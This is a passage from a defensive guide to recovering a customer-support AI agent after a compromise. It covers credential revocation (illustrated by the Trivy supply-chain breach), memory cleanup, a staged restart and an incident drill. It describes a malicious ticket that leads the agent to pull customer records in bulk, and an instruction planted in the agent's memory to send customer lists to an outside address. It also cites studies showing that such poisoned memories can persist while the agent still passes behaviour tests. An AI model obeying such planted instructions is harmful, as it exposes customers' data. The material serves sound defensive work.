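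This may have happened to Trivy, a free security scanner that many companies use when building software. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged token from its automated build system. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the Trivy team replaced credentials on 1 March but left some old ones valid. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* adds that the team did not revoke all the credentials at the same time, so the attackers could have used one that still worked to read the new secrets.

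On 19 March the attackers published versions of Trivy that stole credentials from the companies running it. The team removed these versions about three hours after the attack began. On 22 March the attackers published more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public, which showed that they had regained access.

If the support agent's company suspects its credential broker or build system, it should work in this order:

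1. Stop the tool's automatic jobs, so that it issues no more secrets.
2. From a clean workstation, sign in directly to each issuer with an account that does not depend on the tool. The emergency accounts can serve if nothing else does.
3. Block every old identity that can read the store of secrets, including the tool's own.
4. Build a new tool from a trusted copy, with a new identity.
5. Create the new secrets and put them only in the new tool.
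6. Revoke the old secrets, including any that the team replaced earlier in the same incident.

The third step causes an outage because no program can fetch a secret until the fifth step is complete, but the alternative is to replace everything twice. An old secret that a thief is already using needs to be revoked before the sixth step.

### Bringing the agent back

Guidance on AI incidents from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists the usual recovery steps as updating the affected components, resetting credentials with fewer permissions and restoring from a known good state. For the support agent, the order matters:

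1. Remove the cause. If a ticket misled the agent, take the ticket out of the queue and fix the rule that let it trigger a bulk request. Then give the same ticket to the test copy of the agent to see whether the repair works.
2. Compare the agent's instructions, memory, model version and tools with the approved versions. The same guidance asks whether anyone enabled plugins or widened permissions during the incident.
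3. Create a new identity with only the permissions that the agent's logs show it needs.
4. Restart in stages, with the riskiest work last.
5. Before each stage, write down what will make the team cut the agent off again.

Restoring service under a new identity is safer than re-enabling the old one, though other systems will have to be set up to trust it. Re-enabling the old identity would restore any permission or second credential that an intruder added, and tokens that the suspension had blocked may start to work again. With a new identity, the team has to approve each permission afresh. The team can leave the old identity disabled and treat any attempt to use it as a warning, because no legitimate program should still be using it.

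### Repairing the agent's memory

Many agents save notes from one task to use in the next. If the malicious ticket led the support agent to save "send customer lists to this address when asked", deleting the ticket may not remove the instruction. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening, summarising and ranking memories do not reliably remove such instructions, and that an affected agent can still seem useful in normal work.

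A few good replies therefore do not prove that the memory is clean. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested planted instructions in 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. On average, the instruction survived in memory and came up again in 76.1% of cases but influenced the agent's decisions in only 53.7%. Where the instruction survived without influencing decisions, the agent could have passed a test of its behaviour.

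Repair can also remove too much. In the same tests it deleted the planted content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but harmless memories survived intact in only 62.5%. *memorywire* (2026) uses a score that counts both failures:

recovery = *H*(*E*, *U*) × *R*

*E* is the share of planted entries removed, *U* is the share of usefulness kept, and *R* measures how well the repair stops planted entries from returning. *H* is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, 2*EU*/(*E* + *U*), which is low if either is low. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. A repair with *E* = 0.9, *U* = 0.6 and *R* = 0.9 scores *H* × *R* = 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.65.

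In a test with 30 planted entries, software that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the entries read like plausible facts. Recording the source of each memory helped recovery most. Memorywire's developers also built this test, so it may favor their method, but the reasoning is sound. If the company records which ticket each memory came from, it can delete everything that came from the malicious one, including later summaries.

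Without such records, the company can restore a backup from before the ticket arrived, but one from the following night would bring the instruction back. If nobody knows when the trouble began, the safest choice is to start with an empty memory and keep the old one only as evidence. The support agent can still look up most of what it needs in the help pages.

### Restarting in stages

The company could bring the agent back over about two weeks:

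| Stage | What the agent may do | What moves it to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer invented customers, including the original malicious ticket | Every test passes |
| 2 | Draft replies to real tickets, which staff check and send | 300 drafts without a serious fault |
| 3 | Send its own replies to one ticket in ten | One week without a serious fault |
| 4 | Answer all tickets and prepare refunds that a person approves | The owner and the head of security agree |

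Under the rule used for credential tests, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1% after 300 drafts without a fault. Those drafts are also unlikely to expose a fault that only an unusual ticket triggers, so limits on the agent's permissions have to stay in place after the last stage.

At any stage, the responder on duty should cut the agent off again if it requests more than one customer's records at a time, sends data to a new outside address or tries to create a credential. Any request under the old identity should also stop the restart, because it suggests the team missed something. Agreeing on these conditions beforehand avoids an argument with people who have waited a week to get the agent back.

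### A drill with the support agent

The company can rehearse all this with the test copy of the agent, which has its own credentials and invented customers. A discussion exercise, such as the one from Synergetic Solutions, is cheaper and good for practising decisions, but it cannot reveal problems such as a deputy lacking permission to delete a key. Its scoring list includes whether the team named someone to keep a timed record and whether it kept separate lists of what it knew, suspected and did not know.

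For the live drill, a facilitator plays a thief with copies of the repository token and the database access token. The facilitator has also planted a long-term AWS access key, as if the agent had created it. A program sends a harmless request with each of the three every ten seconds and records whether the service accepts it. A colleague plays the payment company. The drill might go like this:

| Time | What happens |
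|---|---|
| 10:00 | A malicious ticket makes the agent read 200 invented customers' records a minute, too few to set off the automatic suspension |
| 10:04 | An alert reaches the responder on duty, who asks a colleague to keep a timed record |
| 10:05 | The responder starts a copy of the agent's memory and warns the teams |
| 10:08 | The responder orders a full cut; the broker refuses the agent and the authorization server stops issuing tokens to it and its sub-agents |
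| 10:10 | The cloud team closes the role and revokes its sessions; the deputy deletes the model-provider key |
| 10:12 | The database and payment teams block the agent and its sub-agents, but someone mistypes the agent's identifier at the database |
| 10:14 | The head of development deletes the repository token |
| 10:17 | The cloud team revokes the role's sessions again |
| 10:20 | The responder believes the cut is complete and asks for tests from three places |
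| 10:24 | The database accepts the old access token when a tester bypasses the broker |
| 10:26 | The database team corrects the identifier |
| 10:31 | A search by creator finds the planted access key |
| 10:33 | The cloud team deactivates the key, and the last of the facilitator's requests fails |
| 10:45 | The responder reports "unknown" for the payment company's agent, because nobody there has replied |
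| 13:08 | The agent answers its first test ticket with a new identity and an empty memory |

Both mistakes are easy to make in a real incident, and the company would have missed them if the drill had ended at 10:20. Later drills should vary the problem, for example with a false alert, an unreachable head of development or a first explanation that turns out to be wrong. The company could hold a drill every 90 days, when it tests its emergency accounts, and give each fault an owner and a repair date.

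### What to measure

Five measures make one drill comparable with the next:

| Measure | Definition | Result in this drill |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | From the alert reaching a responder to the order to cut | 4 minutes |
| Time to last accepted request | From the order to the last request that any service accepts with any affected credential, including those the agent created | 25 minutes |
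| Share of credentials covered | Credentials that services refuse, divided by all affected credentials known by the end | 6 of 9 at 10:20; 8 of 9 at 10:45 |
| Legitimate work interrupted | Tasks that failed or had to wait, including other programs' tasks | 60 test tickets and one software build |
| Time to restore | From the order to the return of each function | 3 hours for the first reply; refunds not yet restored |

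The nine credentials are the role session, the two database tokens, the repository token, the model-provider key, the sub-agents' two tokens, the planted key and whatever token the payment company's agent holds. The team knew of only seven at 10:20. If it had divided by seven, it would have reported 86% instead of 67%. The company should therefore recalculate the share once the search is over.

The percentage of credentials replaced can mislead even when it is correct. If Cloudflare's "thousands" of credentials meant only 2,000, it had replaced 99.8% of them after the Okta breach. Reports of this percentage should also list the missed credentials and what each can do.

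The accuracy of the time to the last accepted request depends on how often someone tries the credential. In the drill, the facilitator's program tries it every ten seconds, so the result is accurate to about ten seconds. In a real incident, the thief may stop to sleep, so a short time may mean only that nobody tried the credential again.

The company should record how quickly the team decides to cut off agents and how much work that interrupts, because a team that cuts off every agent at the first alert will decide quickly but interrupt a great deal of work. The drill caused only one test build to fail, and that failure revealed that the build was still using the agent's repository token months after the developers thought they had given every build its own.
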